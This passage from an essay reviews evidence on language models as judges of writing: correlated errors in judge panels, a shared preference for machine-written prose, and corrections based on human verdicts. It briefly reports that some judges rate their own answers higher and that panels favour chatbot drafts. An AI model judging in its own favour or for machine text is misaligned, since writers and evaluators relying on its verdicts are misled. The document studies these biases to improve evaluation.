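Using several judges seems safer still, because a majority of nine fairly good judges would nearly always be right if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had answered each question.

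The models often made the same mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The majority of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using judges from different developers made little difference, and the two with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the panel was again worth about two independent votes. It was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%, but a user would need an answer key to know which judge was best.

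*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten open models equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Neither study used literary prose, where the models' errors might be more similar or less similar. Asking one model many times is worse than using either panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model.

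A panel can make a bias that its judges share more harmful. Suppose a person's draft deserves one point more than a chatbot's, but every judge gives the chatbot's draft two extra points for smooth prose. Each judge's individual quirks also typically move the difference by three points in either direction. If those quirks are independent and follow a bell curve, a single judge will pick the chatbot's weaker draft 63% of the time. Averaging nine judges' scores cuts the typical effect of the quirks to one point but leaves the two points for smoothness, so the panel picks the weaker draft 84% of the time.

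Panels of models help when the judges' biases differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge, GLM-4-Flash, rated its own answers 90% higher than the other judges did, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% lower. A method that pulled each judge's ratings towards the group's raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers warn that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

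Agreement within a panel of models can also hide a dispute among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and Nutanong, 2026) compared 26 models with three human examiners on Thai law essays. When the examiners disagreed on a mark, most models sided with the majority, and none consistently reproduced the minority view. A writer whose intended reader has minority tastes could therefore get the same confident but unhelpful verdict from every model.

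### Asking narrower questions

Asking a model which draft is better leaves it to decide which qualities matter. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this decision from how a model reads the text. They had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail.

Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and every judge with a stable view found the other more insightful. The judges disagreed about which quality should count for more. Someone who wants a specific plan would learn more from the judgments of each quality than from the overall vote.

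The 86% is agreement among models, so it doesn't prove they are right. It also leaves out two judges with severe position bias and all verdicts that changed with the order of the drafts. Agreement was lower on some of the qualities that mattered most, such as factual accuracy (64%).

Cao and colleagues learned the weight for each quality from existing labels, some of them human preferences. This raised the judges' average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a test with four judges, using 256 labels from each source of data improved all four judges, but using only 32 made two of them slightly worse. With only two drafts, the writer can set the weights by deciding which of the model's answers matter.

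It may help to ask each question separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. But more questions do not guarantee a better verdict. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), splitting an answer into separate claims worked poorly for finding what the answer had left out. A judge that checks a story paragraph by paragraph may likewise not notice that a scene is missing. Singh and colleagues had a judge record its findings on separate points before choosing a story, and its choices were slightly less consistent when the order changed.

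### Checking the judge against people

The most direct safeguard is to have skilled readers judge some of the pairs first, without seeing the model's verdicts. These pairs should resemble the ones the model will judge later, because a model that does well on two human drafts may still fail when a chatbot wrote one of them.

Human verdicts can also correct a judge's overall results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that also works for tests of disease. Suppose a judge picks the chatbot's draft in 70% of a large set of pairs. On a smaller set with human verdicts, it agrees with readers on 90% of the pairs where they prefer the chatbot's draft, but on only 50% of those where they prefer the person's. The estimated share of pairs in which readers would prefer the chatbot's draft is

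(0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.50.

The chatbot's apparent lead has disappeared. If readers split evenly, the judge would pick the chatbot's draft in 90% of one half and 50% of the other, or 70% overall, as in the example.

The correction needs many human verdicts to be precise. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin of error in this example is about 14 points. Human verdicts on 200 randomly chosen pairs would give a margin of about 7 points without any model. If readers split evenly and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, the judge has to be right about 85% of the time before this method beats the human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

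Other methods combine the two sources more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that several of them gave narrow and accurate margins of error, while the uncorrected margins never included the true win rate when the judge was badly biased. All these methods estimate an overall share, so they can show that a judge picks chatbots too often, but not which of two particular drafts is better.

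### Which tasks suit a model?

Models are more useful for finding specific problems than for choosing a winner. On 30 pairs of stories, Singh and colleagues' judge agreed with the human reader about quality 40% of the time (kappa 0.08) and about which story better followed the instructions 63% of the time (kappa 0.54). The sample is small and each pair had only one human reader, but the difference is large. For instructions that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit, a program is better still.

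Models are also suited to finding language errors. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), GPT-5.5 proofread 15 machine-written Urdu stories and found about 90% of the grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing errors that people had marked. It missed errors that depended on the whole story or on cultural knowledge, such as a character's gender changing over a long passage or a full moon on Eid. A story may therefore still be inconsistent even if a model finds no errors in it.

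For longer stories, the model can look for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages. The checking program in *Lost in Stories* (2026) does this, and also records where the passages are and why they conflict. The writer can then look them up and dismiss a false alarm, which is much harder to do with a general claim that one draft has a stronger voice.

Identifying a draft's most important weakness is harder. A missing sentence is easier to notice than a competent scene that doesn't work, and in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's comments ranked better on stories the researchers had deliberately damaged than on the originals.

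Present evidence suggests that models are poorly suited to choosing the better of two competent drafts, because their agreement with professionals' edits is low. They are even less suited to choosing between human and machine prose, because their preference for machine prose can determine which draft they choose. A learned rubric may reduce that preference, but only for the kinds of text it has been tested on.

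The writer can ask the model to find errors and missed instructions in each draft, check the passages it quotes, and fix the real problems. The model can then compare the drafts on a few qualities that matter to the writer, in both orders and without being told who wrote them. If the answers change with the order, or the choice comes down to which draft reads better, another human reader is more useful than another model.

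With 200 pairs, skilled readers can first judge about 50 chosen at random. That is enough to tell a model that agrees with them 70% of the time from chance, but not one that agrees 55% of the time. If the model passes, it can judge the remaining 150 pairs in both orders, and the readers can focus on those where its verdict changes with the order. They should also read a sample of the pairs where its verdict stays the same, because a shared taste for machine prose would go unnoticed there.
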